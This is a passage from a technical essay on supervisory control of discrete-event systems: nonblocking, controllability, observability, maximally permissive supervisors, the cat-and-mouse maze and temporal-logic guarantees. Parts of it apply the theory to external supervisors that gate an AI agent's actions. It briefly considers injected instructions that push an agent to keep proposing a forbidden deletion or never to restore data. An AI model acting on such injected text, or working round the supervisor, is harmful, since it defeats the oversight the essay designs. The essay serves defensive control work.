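The solution is to add the relevant part of the history to the state. For this rule, a component with two states, "never broken" and "has broken", is enough. The break event leads from the first to the second. The joint model then has two versions of Idle, and the designer forbids the state in which the machine is Working and has broken before.

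On this model, the program deletes only the forbidden state. The start event that leads there is controllable, so no remaining state can reach it by an uncontrollable event. Both versions of Idle are marked, and every remaining state can still reach a marked state. The result is the better of the two supervisors described earlier for this rule, the one that allows the repair and disables every later start.

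Ehlers and colleagues prove that this construction works in general. They combine the plant with an automaton that tracks the requirement, and show that a supervisor solves the original problem exactly when it solves the problem for the combined plant. In the combined problem, the supervisor only has to be nonblocking and restrict the plant as little as possible, and the solution always depends only on the current combined state.

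Their example is a coffee machine that can grind beans, brew and deliver a cup. It has two recipes: one grind followed by two brews, and two grinds followed by three brews. The plant has only two states, idle and busy, so it doesn't record whether a cup is ready. The automaton for the requirement counts the grinds and brews, so the supervisor can prevent delivery until the machine has completed a recipe. After the first grind, the supervisor allows either another grind or a brew, since both can still lead to a proper cup. The machine's next action determines which recipe it follows.

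### The cat and the mouse

The maze in Ramadge and Wonham's survey shows the algorithm at work on a slightly larger model. Its five rooms are numbered 0 to 4, and the doors lead as follows:

| Cat's door | Leads | Mouse's door | Leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 0 to 1 | m1 | 0 to 2 |
| c2 | 1 to 2 | m2 | 2 to 1 |
| c3 | 2 to 0 | m3 | 1 to 0 |
| c4 | 0 to 3 | m4 | 0 to 4 |
| c5 | 3 to 4 | m5 | 4 to 3 |
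| c6 | 4 to 0 | m6 | 3 to 0 |
| c7 | between 1 and 3, both ways | | |

The supervisor can shut every door except c7. The cat starts in room 2 and the mouse in room 4. We write the cat's room first, so the initial state is (2, 4), which is also the only marked state.

Deleting the five forbidden states, in which the animals share a room, leaves 20 of the 25 joint states. Of these, (1, 3) and (3, 1) are exposed because the cat could walk through c7 into the mouse's room. Deleting them leaves 18, none of which is exposed.

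A designer who cared only about safety could stop here and shut a door whenever it leads out of these 18 states. From the start, the system could then reach seven states: (2, 4), (0, 4), (1, 4), (3, 4), (2, 3), (2, 0) and (0, 3). The last of these is a deadlock. It comes about if the cat leaves home through c3 and the mouse leaves through m5, in either order. With the cat in room 0 and the mouse in room 3, the supervisor has to shut every door they could use:

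- c4 would take the cat straight to the mouse.
- m6 would take the mouse straight to the cat.
- c1 would take the cat to room 1, from which it could reach the mouse through c7.

The mouse is safe, but neither animal can ever move again.

The program therefore deletes the stranded states, which are nine of the 18. They include the deadlock at (0, 3) and a livelock. When the mouse is in room 2, the cat can walk round rooms 0, 3 and 4 indefinitely, but no safe sequence of moves takes both animals home. Under the safety supervisor, (0, 3) is the only stranded state the system can reach from (2, 4), so deleting the other eight doesn't change its behaviour.

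Nine states remain. None of them is exposed, because c7 connects (1, 4) only with (3, 4), and (1, 0) only with (3, 0), and all four are still there. The second pass therefore changes nothing. Three of the remaining states, (1, 0), (3, 0) and (2, 1), can't be reached from the start, so the closed loop has six. The table shows which of the doors leading out of the animals' current rooms are open in each:

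| Cat, mouse | Open | Shut |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | c3, m5 | none |
| (0, 4) | c1, c4 | m5 |
| (1, 4) | c2, c7 | m5 |
| (3, 4) | c7 | c5, m5 |
| (2, 3) | m6 | c3 |
| (2, 0) | m4 | c3, m1 |

This supervisor adds only two refusals to those of the safety supervisor. It shuts m5 when the cat is in room 0, and it shuts c3 when the mouse is in room 3. Both events would lead to the deadlock at (0, 3), but the safety supervisor allows them because neither would put the animals in the same room or let them meet through c7.

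Ramadge and Wonham summarise the result as rules for the doors. When both animals are at home, either may leave. If the cat leaves room 2, the supervisor confines the mouse to room 4 and shuts door c5, so the cat can move about the other rooms without reaching the mouse. If the mouse leaves room 4, the supervisor confines the cat to room 2 and lets the mouse use rooms 0, 3 and 4, from which it can get home.

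A simple supervisor can enforce these rules. Doors c5 and m1 can always stay shut, because whenever an animal could use one of them, the other animal is in the room it leads to. The supervisor then only has to operate c3 and m5, the doors by which the animals leave home. Ramadge and Wonham reduce the supervisor to an automaton with two states. In one, both animals are at home and both doors are open. In the other, one animal is out and both doors can be shut, since the animal that is out doesn't need the door it left by. The automaton returns to the first state when the cat comes home through c2 or the mouse through m4.

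The solution relies on c7, the only open door when the cat is in room 3 and the mouse is at home. The cat can get home through rooms 1 and 2, but the supervisor cannot force it to. The solution is nonblocking because the cat could use the door, even if it never does.

If c7 led only from room 1 to room 3, the cat would be trapped in room 3 while the mouse was at home, so (3, 4) would be stranded. The state (1, 4) would then have to be removed too, because the supervisor could not stop the cat from walking on to room 3. Without those two states, the cat would have no way home from room 0, so (0, 4) would also be removed. The supervisor would have to keep c3 shut from the beginning, confining the cat to its starting room and letting only the mouse move, even though the rule about sharing a room had not changed.

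### What the computation costs

A model with n states and e events has at most n × e transitions, because each event leads from a given state to at most one other. *Quantitatively Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2021) uses the same count in its analysis.

In one pass, the program examines each transition at most twice, once to find the exposed states and once in the backward search. This assumes that the search keeps a list of the states it still has to process, instead of scanning all of K again at every step. Every pass except the last deletes at least one state, so there are at most n + 1 passes. The total is therefore at most

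2 × n × e × (n + 1)

examinations of a transition, which is of order n²e, or the number of states squared times the number of events. Gu and Zhu derive the same bound for their version.

In the maze, n is 25 and e is 13, so the formula gives 16,900, but the actual effort is much smaller. The cat has eight possible moves for each of the mouse's five positions, and the mouse has six for each of the cat's five, which makes 70 transitions. Two passes examine these transitions at most 280 times in total.

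But the number of passes can grow with n. In a long chain built like the snapshot model without discard, deleting an exposed state strands the state before it, and deleting that stranded state exposes the next. Each pass then deletes only two states, and the program has to go through the whole model again to find the next pair.

A requirement that needs its own automaton also increases the amount of computation. If the plant has n states and the automaton has m, the combined model can have up to n × m states. Ehlers and colleagues therefore give the worst-case complexity as order n²m², leaving out the number of events, and identify two special cases in which order nm is enough.

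In the first case, the requirement counts every permitted history as complete. Nothing can then be stranded, so the program only has to delete exposed states, and a single backward search from the forbidden states finds them all. The safety version of the maze is an example. In the second case, every cycle in the plant passes through a marked state. This rules out livelock, because a system that keeps moving must eventually reach a marked state. To find the stranded states, the program only has to look for unmarked states with no transitions left, which it can do by counting down each state's remaining transitions as it deletes others. The snapshot model meets this condition because all its cycles go through H. The maze does not, because the cat can go back and forth through c7 without either animal getting closer to home.

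Stronger guarantees can require more computation. *Quantitatively Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* limits the number of steps to completion to N, and its algorithm alternates between enforcing that limit and handling uncontrollable events. The amount of computation then grows with N as well as with the model's size.

All of this happens before the system runs. The finished supervisor is a table of the events it allows in each state, so at run time it only tracks the current state and looks up the allowed events. In a model with several components, though, n is the number of joint states, which can multiply with each added component, so an algorithm that is polynomial in n can still be impractical.

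## Why a least restrictive supervisor exists, and when it does not

The algorithm in the previous section returns one supervisor that permits everything any safe nonblocking supervisor could permit. Such a single best answer exists as long as the supervisor sees every event, because of a property of languages called controllability. Many other design problems have several best compromises, none of them better than the others.

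### What a supervisor can achieve

Let K be a set of histories that a designer would like the closed loop to complete. K̄, the prefix closure of K, contains every initial part of every string in K, including the strings themselves. Ramadge and Wonham call K controllable if

K̄Σu ∩ L(G) ⊆ K̄

The left side is the set of strings that the plant can produce by extending a history in K̄ with one uncontrollable event. The condition requires all these strings to be in K̄, so no uncontrollable event can take the plant from a history that K allows to one that it doesn't.

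In the three-state machine, start (α) and repair (μ) are controllable, while finish (β) and break (λ) are not. Suppose the designer wants jobs without breakdowns, K = (αβ)\*. The set of prefixes of K is K̄ = (αβ)\*(ε + α), which contains α. After α, the machine can break, which produces αλ. Since λ is uncontrollable and αλ is not in K̄, K is not controllable.

Now let K = (αβ)\*(ε + αλμ), which allows one breakdown and its repair but nothing afterwards. Then K̄ = (αβ)\*(ε + α + αλ + αλμ). K is controllable because uncontrollable events are possible only while the machine is Working, and both finish and break then lead to histories in K̄. K is the language of the earlier supervisor that allows a repair and refuses every later start.

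A nonblocking supervisor also needs K to be Lm-closed, which means that

K̄ ∩ Lm(G) = K

K must contain every prefix of its strings that the plant marks as complete. Suppose the designer wants the machine to run exactly one cycle, so K = {αβ, αλμ}. This language is controllable, but it omits the empty string ε, which the plant marks as complete because the machine starts in the marked state Idle. A supervisor can stop the machine after one cycle, but it cannot make ε count as incomplete. To do that, the designer has to add a component to the plant that stays unmarked until the cycle ends.

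By Ramadge and Wonham's Proposition 4.1, for any nonempty K within Lm(G), there is a nonblocking supervisor f with Lm(G, f) = K if and only if K is controllable and Lm-closed.

To prove that the conditions suffice, we construct a supervisor. After each history w in K̄, it allows all uncontrollable events and every controllable event σ for which wσ is also in K̄. Controllability ensures that the plant never leaves K̄, and the supervisor allows every step that stays in K̄, so the closed loop produces exactly K̄. Its completed histories are K̄ ∩ Lm(G), which equals K. Every string in K̄ is a prefix of a string in K, so the supervisor is nonblocking.

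Conversely, suppose that a nonblocking supervisor f achieves K. Then L(G, f) = K̄, because f is nonblocking. Since f cannot disable an uncontrollable event, K is controllable. The completed histories of the closed loop are L(G, f) ∩ Lm(G) = K̄ ∩ Lm(G), so K is Lm-closed. Ramadge and Wonham state the proposition for a plant that is itself nonblocking, but this argument doesn't use that assumption, so it also applies to the snapshot model with only H marked, which blocks without a supervisor.

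The proposition also covers the case where nonblocking is not required. A nonempty K within L(G) is then the full set of histories of some closed loop exactly when K is controllable and equal to its own prefix closure. The supervisor that disables every repair generates (αβ)\*(ε + α + αλ), which meets both conditions even though the machine can never leave Down once it gets there.

A program can check controllability quickly. Ramadge and Wonham give the time as order nm, where n is the number of states in the automaton for K and m is the number in the plant. An engineer can therefore find out whether a rule is enforceable as written before computing anything else.

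### Why there is a largest achievable language

When a requirement is not controllable, a supervisor can enforce only part of it, and different supervisors may enforce different parts. In the maze, one safe supervisor could keep the mouse at home for good and let the cat roam, and another could do the reverse. Neither permits everything the other does. But a third supervisor can leave both doors open until one animal leaves, and from then on act as the supervisor that lets that animal roam. It permits only histories that at least one of the first two permits, so it is safe too.

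The general argument has the same form. Let K₁ and K₂ be controllable, and let w be a prefix of some string in K₁ ∪ K₂. That string is in K₁ or K₂, say K₁. Suppose that an uncontrollable event σ can follow w in the plant. Because K₁ is controllable, wσ is a prefix of a string in K₁, and therefore of a string in the union. So K₁ ∪ K₂ is controllable.

The same argument works for any number of languages, even infinitely many. Unions also preserve Lm-closure. If a string is complete in the plant and is a prefix of a string in the union, it is a prefix of a string in one of the languages. That language is Lm-closed, so it contains the prefix.

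The union of all the controllable, Lm-closed languages that obey the requirements is also controllable and Lm-closed, and it obeys the requirements too. It contains every other such language, so it is the largest achievable language, which Ramadge and Wonham write as K↑. By the proposition, a nonblocking supervisor achieves it if it isn't empty. Merging supervisors this way cannot cause blocking, because any way of finishing that one of them permitted remains available.

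K↑ always exists because the empty language is trivially controllable, so there is always at least one candidate. But K↑ may be empty, and then no supervisor can produce it, because the language of any closed loop contains at least the empty history ε, even if the plant never moves.

Gu and Zhu make the same argument about states. They consider sets of permitted states with two properties: no uncontrollable event leads out of the set, and every state in it has a path to a marked state that stays inside the set. The union of such sets also has both properties, so there is a largest one, and the algorithm deletes states until only that set remains. The states that a plant can reach under any safe nonblocking supervisor form such a set, so they lie within the largest one.

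If the algorithm deletes the initial state, therefore, no safe nonblocking supervisor exists for that model, however it is programmed and however much memory it has. The designer has to relax a requirement or change the plant. For instance, after one version of their model of a release agent turned out to have no solution, Gu and Zhu added a step that the supervisor can refuse. Because the result depends on the model's accuracy, a designer who has classed an event as uncontrollable out of caution should check that classification before giving up.

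Ramadge and Wonham warn that control problems do not always have a best solution. They mention that one no longer exists in extensions of the theory to communication delays and simultaneous events. When a best solution does exist, it also makes the computation easier, because a program can look for one natural solution instead of searching through rival candidates.

### Events the supervisor cannot see

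The merged supervisor in the maze worked because it could observe which animal had left. Suppose instead that an agent has a tested program in a folder. Let u be the event that the agent changes the program, and b the event that it releases the program. Both are controllable, and the supervisor can prevent u by locking the folder. But it observes only b, because no log records writes to the folder. The sequence "u then b" is forbidden because it would release untested code.

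To keep the model small, let u happen at most once and nothing follow b. Then L(G) = {ε, u, b, ub}, and every history except ub is permitted and counts as complete. A supervisor that observed both events would allow both at the start and disable b after u, which gives {ε, u, b}.

Without the log, the supervisor has seen nothing after ε and nothing after u, so it has to make the same decision about b in both cases. It has three safe options:

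- Lock the folder and allow the release, which gives {ε, b}.
- Leave the folder open and refuse the release, which gives {ε, u}.
- Refuse both, which gives {ε}.

A supervisor that allows both u and b also allows ub, so no supervisor can achieve exactly the union of {ε, u} and {ε, b}. Neither language contains the other, so there is no least restrictive supervisor here, and someone has to decide whether the agent may edit the program or release it.

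Lin and Wonham introduced the condition that describes this situation, observability, in 1988. Let P be the projection that erases unobserved events from a history, so that P(u) = ε and P(ub) = b. A supervisor with partial observation must make the same decision after any two histories with the same projection. In Ramadge and Wonham's version, for a language K that equals its prefix closure, K is observable if it contains no two histories s and s′ such that

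- P(s) = P(s′), and
- for some event σ, sσ is in K, while s′σ is in L(G) but not in K.

The language {ε, u, b} is not observable, as s = ε, s′ = u and σ = b show. The supervisor would have to allow b after ε and disable it after u, although the two histories look the same. A nonempty language of this kind is the full set of histories of some closed loop under partial observation exactly when it is controllable and observable. Unions preserve controllability but not observability, as the folder example shows, so the earlier proof doesn't apply here.

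*Discussion on Supervisory Control by Solving Automata Equation* (2009) proves that a largest solution exists whenever the problem is solvable and every unobserved event is also uncontrollable. The supervisor then never has to decide whether to enable or disable an event it can't see. An agent's tool calls satisfy this condition if they all pass through the supervisor, because it sees each call it is asked to allow. The condition fails when the supervisor can open or close a route, such as a shared folder or a shell session, without seeing what passes through it.

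Even the largest solution may be poor. Suppose other people can write to the folder and no lock keeps them out, so that u is uncontrollable as well as unobserved. The supervisor must then always refuse the release, and the largest achievable language is {ε, u}. A log of the changes would enlarge it to {ε, u, b}, so adding one would help the designer more than any change to the supervisor.

### Choosing among maximal supervisors

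One way to get a unique answer when unobserved events are controllable is to demand more than observability. A language K that equals its prefix closure is normal if

K = L(G) ∩ P⁻¹(P(K))

where P⁻¹ collects all histories with a given projection. This means that the supervisor can always tell from what it has seen whether the history so far belongs to K. Every normal language is observable, and unions preserve normality, so a largest controllable and normal language exists. Ramadge and Wonham use it as an approximation when the requirement itself is out of reach.

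For the folder, the largest normal language is {ε, u}. It can't contain b, because ub has the same projection as b and would have to be included too. The approximation therefore leaves the folder open and never permits a release. In general, a supervisor for a controllable normal language never needs to disable an event it can't observe, so this method never locks the folder, even if the agent's whole purpose is to release the program.

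Ramadge and Wonham apply the method to two vehicles on a one-way track with four sections, where the supervisor doesn't see every move between sections. Removing the collisions from the model leaves 30 states, and the largest controllable normal language needs 26. Under the resulting supervisor, if one vehicle sets out first, the other must wait in the station until the first has reached the last section.

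Later work made the approximation less strict. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) defines a property between normality and observability that unions also preserve. It reports that the largest language with this property is generally larger than the largest normal one, and gives a guideway and a system of automated vehicles as examples. *A Uniform Approach to Maximal Permissiveness in Modular Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) distinguishes several approximations of this kind. For the folder, however, relative observability gives the same answer as normality if the comparison is with all permitted histories.

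The alternative is to give up uniqueness and look for a maximal supervisor, meaning that no other acceptable supervisor allows everything it allows and more. Locking the folder and leaving it open are both maximal. *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Supervisors for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Yin and Lafortune, 2015) presents what it describes as the first algorithm that computes a safe, nonblocking, maximal supervisor under partial observation whenever one exists.

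The method tracks the set of states the plant might be in, given what the supervisor has observed. It builds a structure in which the supervisor's decisions alternate with observations, and removes the decisions that could lead to a forbidden state. For the folder, it removes the decision to allow both u and b, because an observed release might then have followed an unobserved change, and it keeps the other three decisions. After these removals, the structure contains every safe supervisor. A version for nonblocking contains every supervisor that is both safe and nonblocking.

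The method can require a great deal of computation, because a plant with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of states, which is more than a million when n is 20. Ramadge and Wonham note that most discrete control problems with partial information, including the general supervisory control problem, are NP-complete or harder, so no known algorithm solves them efficiently in the worst case.

A maximal supervisor may also be a bad choice. Yin and Lafortune, in *On Maximal Permissiveness in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems* (2016), point out that earlier methods were greedy, meaning that the supervisor allowed as much as it could at each step. Allowing less at one step may let it allow more later, and a greedy supervisor may exclude something that the designer needs. Leaving the folder open is greedy and maximal, but it excludes the release.

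Their remedy is to let the designer start from a supervisor that already permits the necessary behaviour. For requirements that concern only safety, they show how to check whether this supervisor is maximal and, if it isn't, how to compute one that permits strictly more. *On the Maximally-Permissive Range Control Problem in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems* likewise adds a lower bound on behaviour to the usual upper bound. If the designer of the folder system requires that a release be possible, only the supervisor that locks the folder is left.

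### When a refused agent tries again

Even with full observation, "least restrictive" compares supervisors only by the histories they permit, not by the retries they cause. Each retry requires an AI agent to call its language model again. Gu and Zhu ask which supervisor hinders such an agent least.

Their example has a start, a room and a goal. At the start, the agent proposes entering the room with probability a, and otherwise going directly to the goal. Inside the room, it proposes a forbidden action with probability b, and otherwise leaving for the goal. The room could be a session on a production server, which is harmless in itself but where the agent may try to delete something.

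The maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent enter the room, because the room is safe and has a way out, and disables only the forbidden action. A stricter supervisor that also disables entry is safe and nonblocking too.

Count each proposal as one call to the language model. Under the permissive supervisor, the agent's first proposal always succeeds. With probability a it leads to the room, where the agent leaves on any given try with probability 1 − b and so needs 1/(1 − b) tries on average. The expected number of calls is

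1 + a/(1 − b)

Under the strict supervisor, the agent stays at the start until it proposes the direct route, which takes an average of

1/(1 − a)

calls. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, the permissive supervisor costs 6 calls and the strict one 2. If b rises to 0.99, for instance because an injected instruction keeps asking for the forbidden action, the permissive supervisor costs 51 calls and the strict one still costs 2. For a fixed a, the ratio grows without limit as b approaches 1.

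Since 1/(1 − a) equals 1 + a/(1 − a), the strict supervisor does better on this measure exactly when b is greater than a. Counting only refusals changes the figures, but the strict supervisor still does better in this case. The agent receives 4.5 refusals on average under the permissive supervisor and 1 under the strict one.

When the number of calls is limited, needing extra calls can make the agent fail. If the agent may make N calls, it fails under the permissive supervisor when it enters the room and then proposes the forbidden action on every remaining call, which has probability a × bᴺ⁻¹. Under the strict supervisor it fails with probability aᴺ. For N = 10 and the original values of a and b, the probability of failure is about 19 per cent under the permissive supervisor and 0.1 per cent under the strict one.

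This is consistent with the existence theorem, because the permissive supervisor allows every history that the strict one allows, as well as those that pass through the room. Gu and Zhu also show that no safe nonblocking supervisor uses fewer calls per visit to any given state than the permissive one. The strict supervisor saves calls only by keeping the agent away from a state where it would make many futile proposals.

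They turn this comparison into a general rule. Let J(M) be the lowest expected cost of finishing from state M, let a refusal cost 1, and let an allowed call cost c, which is 1 if all calls count and 0 if only refusals do. For an action that leads from M to M′ and that the maximally permissive supervisor allows, the rule is to refuse it exactly when

c + J(M′) > 1 + J(M)

The left side is the cost of allowing the action and continuing from M′, and the right side is the cost of refusing it and letting the agent try again from M. With c = 1, the rule refuses any action that raises J, the cost of finishing. In the example, J is 10 in the room and 2 at the start, so the supervisor refuses entry. If b were 0.2, J would be 1.25 in the room and 1.625 at the start, and the supervisor would allow entry.

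The same reasoning can determine which of two tasks, X and Y, an agent should do first when either order is allowed. Suppose that at the start the agent proposes each with probability 0.5 on each call. After X it proposes Y with probability only 0.1, because it keeps asking for something premature, but after Y it proposes X with probability 0.5. The second task then takes 10 calls on average if X comes first and 2 if Y does. The supervisor should therefore refuse X until Y is done, because waiting for the agent to propose Y at the start takes only 2 calls on average, and doing Y first saves 8.

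To use the rule, a designer must estimate how often the agent proposes each action in each state. A bad estimate can greatly increase the number of calls the agent needs. In one of Gu and Zhu's examples, the true values are a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, but the designer estimates 0.5 and 0.99. The rule then bars the room, and the agent needs 100 calls on average, compared with 2 under the permissive supervisor.

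But a wrong estimate can't make the system unsafe, because the rule only adds refusals to those of the maximally permissive supervisor, which already allows only safe actions. The extra refusals can remove a way to finish, but Gu and Zhu prove that the supervisor remains nonblocking if the estimate gives a positive probability to every action that the maximally permissive supervisor allows.

The calculation of the number of calls also assumes that the agent draws from the same probabilities after a refusal as before it. Gu and Zhu acknowledge that a real agent may adapt, repeat the same call or abandon the task. If the agent never repeats a refused proposal, then with a = 0.5 and b = 0.9 the permissive supervisor needs 1 + a(1 + b) = 1.95 calls on average and the strict one 1 + a = 1.5, so most of the difference disappears. If the agent instead repeats a refused proposal forever, it gets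 stuck with probability ab = 0.45 under the permissive supervisor and a = 0.5 under the strict one, so the permissive supervisor does slightly better.

The model also assumes that the supervisor doesn't tell the agent in advance which actions it would allow. An agent with that list could avoid many refusals by choosing from it, but an attacker who controls the agent's instructions would get the list too. Hiding the list only slows the attacker down, since each refusal still reveals something about what the supervisor permits.

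## What the guarantee promises and what it leaves open

A nonblocking supervisor guarantees that the system can get back to a marked state, but not that it will. Whether it does depends on which of the allowed events happen, and the supervisor does not choose among them. Stronger guarantees exist, but they allow less freedom, require more computation, or rest on assumptions about the agent and its surroundings.

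### The guarantee as a formula

Computer scientists state such properties in temporal logic. The branching-time logic CTL suits this one, because its formulas describe the whole tree of a system's possible futures. In CTL, nonblocking is

AG EF marked

and the letters read as follows:

- A: on every run from the present state,
- G: at every moment of that run,
- E: there is some way to continue
- F: that sooner or later reaches a marked state.

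Linear-time logic cannot express this, because its formulas constrain each run separately.

Changing one letter gives AG AF marked, which means that *every* way to continue eventually reaches a marked state. The supervised maze satisfies the first formula but not the second, because the cat can always get home but can also walk back and forth through door c7 forever.

Ehlers and colleagues use the first formula to connect supervisory control with reactive synthesis, the field that computes programs from logical requirements. There, the program and its environment play a game on a graph, and the program has to meet the requirement however the environment plays. To turn a plant into such a graph, they make each plant state x a node at which the supervisor moves. It can move to a node (x, c) for any controllable event c possible in x, or to a node (x, none), where it allows no controllable event.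 Then the environment moves. From (x, c) it can produce c or any uncontrollable event possible in x. From (x, none) it can produce only an uncontrollable event, and if no such event is possible in x, the play returns to x.

In the original snapshot model, the supervisor has two moves at B. After (B, restore), the environment can choose between the restore, which leads to H, and the expiry, which leads to C. After (B, none), only the expiry is possible. The supervisor can't exclude C either way, so the algorithm deleted B. At C the only move is (C, none), which leads back to C, so the plant's deadlock appears in the graph as an endless loop.

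A strategy in this game may keep several moves open at once. Ehlers and colleagues prove that the most permissive strategy for AG EF marked corresponds exactly to the maximally permissive nonblocking supervisor. The translation takes little computation, since a plant with n states and m controllable events gives a graph with n(m + 2) nodes, which is 24 for the snapshot model.

### A return that depends on someone else

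The earlier event "rebuild", in which people restore lost data by hand, counted as a way back even if nobody wanted to rely on it. An uncontrollable event "recover" from C to H, in which the storage provider restores the data from its own archive, also counts. With H as the only marked state, every state then passes, and the supervisor refuses nothing even though the snapshot may expire at any time.

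At C, however, the agent can do nothing to bring the data back. The provider may take weeks or decline to help. The formula does not distinguish recovery by the provider from the restore at B, since each is a single event that leads to H.

Under nonblocking, the supervisor must therefore be prepared for an uncontrollable event that leads to a bad state to happen at any moment, but it can rely on one that leads to a marked state merely because that event could happen. Classing the recover event as non-progressive removes this second, optimistic assumption.

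### A system that can circle forever

The second gap appears even when the way back is entirely controllable. With the snapshot pinned, the system stays within H, A and B, and every cycle passes through H. Adding a controllable event "inspect" lets the agent read the changed database while staying at B.

The closed loop is still nonblocking because restore remains available after every inspection. But the agent may keep inspecting forever, leaving the change in force. This differs from the printer's livelock, where no event led out of the loop.

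### Forcing the return

A designer who wants to exclude both gaps can require AG AF marked, which means that the system always eventually returns to a marked state, whatever the environment does. To find the states from which a supervisor can force this, a program again works backwards from the marked states, but with a stricter rule. It adds a state only if the supervisor can ensure that at least one event is possible there and that every possible event leads to a state already collected.

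With the pinned snapshot, the program adds B because the supervisor can refuse everything there except restore. It then adds A because discard leads to H and apply leads to B, and the agent can still do its work.

The result is different if the snapshot can expire and only the provider can recover the data. CTL covers only runs that never stop, and recover is the only event at C, so the program would include C among the states from which return is certain. To represent a provider that may never act, the designer has to add an uncontrollable "wait" event that leaves the system at C. The program then excludes C, and also B, because the snapshot may expire there. The supervisor therefore has to refuse every change.

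If the agent may also sit idle at B, the designer needs a "wait" event there too. The return is then not certain even with the snapshot pinned, because refusing every alternative to restore does not make the agent propose it. Forcing a return requires a controller that can pick an allowed event and execute it.

Another drawback is that a most permissive solution may not exist. If we set aside the idle agent, one supervisor could allow a single inspection per change before requiring restore, another ten, and another a thousand. All of them force a return, but none is the most permissive, because a higher limit is always possible. A supervisor that allowed everything any of them allows would permit endless inspection.

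Merging nonblocking supervisors yields a largest nonblocking one, but merging may not preserve AG AF marked, the requirement that every run keeps reaching marked states. When infinitely many supervisors are merged, the result may allow an endless run that none of them allowed alone. This is why people working on reactive synthesis usually look for any strategy that works rather than the most permissive one.

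### Conditions on endless runs

Some systems are meant to run without end, and their designers want to constrain the endless runs directly. Jiao, Zhang and Cai (2021), in *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior*, call a closed loop ω-nonblocking if it meets three conditions:

- It is nonblocking in the ordinary sense.
- Every finite history can continue forever.
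- Every endless run visits marked states infinitely often.

The third condition excludes endless inspection, even though a way out of the loop exists.

Their example is a robot that moves among five zones. It must avoid a dangerous zone and inspect zone 1 again and again, and it can recharge in two other zones, which are marked. A supervisor computed with John Thistle and Wonham's earlier theory of endless runs enforces the inspections. But after leaving its base, the robot may repeat the same two moves forever and never recharge.

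Two simple repairs fail. If the designer adds the charging zones to the inspection states, the robot can satisfy the requirement by recharging forever without visiting zone 1. If the designer counts only states that are both an inspection zone and a charging zone, no state qualifies. The two requirements have to stay separate, much as the colours did for an agent with several tasks.

A most permissive supervisor may not exist here either, so Jiao and colleagues also ask the designer for a minimum that the supervisor must allow. In the snapshot model, the acceptable endless runs are those with finitely many inspections after each change. No supervisor can allow exactly these runs, because it decides after finite histories, and if it always allows one more inspection, it also allows an endless series of them. But if the designer only requires that three inspections be allowed after each change,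 a supervisor can allow three and refuse the fourth.

Even an ω-nonblocking supervisor does not make anything happen. If the agent stops proposing actions at B, the run is finite, so the third condition does not apply.

### Requirements that rest on assumptions

A requirement that must hold whatever the environment does is often impossible to meet. Ehlers and colleagues illustrate this with a controller for a coffee machine. Whenever someone presses the button, the machine must grind for two steps, beginning at once, and then brew for three steps without grinding. If someone presses it in two successive steps, the machine cannot comply, because in the third step it would have to grind for the second press and brew without grinding for the first.

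One remedy is to assume that nobody presses the button while the machine is busy. The controller then has to meet the requirement only if the assumption holds. But a controller can also satisfy this conditional requirement by making the assumption false.

*Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (Majumdar and Schmuck, 2020) gives an example with three states, p₀, p₁ and p₂. The plant is assumed to visit p₂ again and again, and the supervisor must ensure that, if it does, it also visits p₁ again and again. A supervisor that disables both controllable events keeps the plant at p₀ forever. It formally meets the requirement because the assumption never holds.

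The snapshot model has the same loophole. A supervisor that refuses every change meets a requirement that, if the system is at B again and again, it also returns to H again and again.

An obliging game closes the loophole by requiring the controller to *ensure* a strong condition on every run and keep a weak condition *possible* after every finite history. For the snapshot, the strong condition is the conditional requirement just given, and the weak one is that the system visits B again and again. A supervisor that refuses every change now fails the weak condition. One that allows unlimited inspection fails the strong condition, because the system could stay at B and never return to H. With the snapshot pinned, a supervisor that allows changes but limits the inspections after each one satisfies both.

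To solve such a game, Majumdar and Schmuck use a known construction that adds a second copy of the game graph. In the first copy, the plant chooses its own events. At any point it may instead hand the choice to the controller, which moves the play to the second copy. If the plant keeps handing over its choices, the controller has to produce a continuation that satisfies both conditions. It must therefore avoid any state from which the weak condition cannot be satisfied. The real plant never hands over its choices, but because the game allows it to, the computed strategy always keeps such a continuation available.

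The construction turns the problem into an ordinary game, for which algorithms exist, but the game can be large. With n nodes in the original graph, it has about

n × k² × k! × 2^O(l)

nodes. Here k is the number of alternatives in the strong condition, each of the form "visit these states infinitely often and those only finitely often", and l is the number of clauses in the weak condition. For k = 5, the factor k² × k! alone is 3,000. The program then still has to solve the game.

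### Return with probability one

Another way to strengthen the promise leaves the supervisor as it is and adds assumptions about how the agent and its environment behave. Gu and Zhu consider an agent that proposes actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. They assume that:

- the agent proposes every action that the maximally permissive supervisor allows with positive probability;
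- every possible environment event has positive probability;
- neither side can permanently keep the other from moving.

The supervisor must also allow at least one action whenever the environment has no move. Under these conditions, a supervised run finishes with probability one exactly when the closed loop is nonblocking.

This holds because the model has finitely many states. If the closed loop is nonblocking, there are numbers L and p > 0 such that, from any state it can reach, the run finishes within L rounds with probability at least p. The probability that it is still going after k × L rounds is then at most (1 − p)^k, which tends to zero as k grows. If the closed loop is blocking, the run has a positive probability of reaching a state from which it can't finish.

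The same reasoning covers the return from B. Suppose that on each call the agent proposes restore with probability 0.01 and otherwise inspects. It will restore the database with probability one, but no fixed number of calls is guaranteed to be enough. It needs 100 calls on average, and with probability 0.37 it has still not restored the database after 100.

The guarantee also depends on the probabilities staying the same. Suppose the agent proposes restore with probability 1/2 on the first call, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on. Each probability is positive, yet the chance that the agent never restores the database is about 0.29. Gu and Zhu note that their termination results need fixed probabilities, while safety does not.

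For an AI agent this is a serious limitation. An instruction hidden in a file might persuade the agent never to propose restore, which makes the probability zero. The supervisor's refusals still hold and return is still possible, but we can no longer predict that the agent will return. The assumption is more plausible for technical failures, such as when a program keeps retrying a restore command that sometimes times out. Even then, it is false if every attempt fails for the same lasting reason, such as an expired password.

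### The case for the weaker guarantee

Nonblocking is still worth enforcing despite these gaps because, whatever the agent proposes, it rules out the worst case, a state from which there is no way back. After the deletion at PocketOS, the company had every reason to restore the data without being forced to, but it lacked the means. When someone competent wants the system back and can issue the command, the supervisor may only have to keep the way open.

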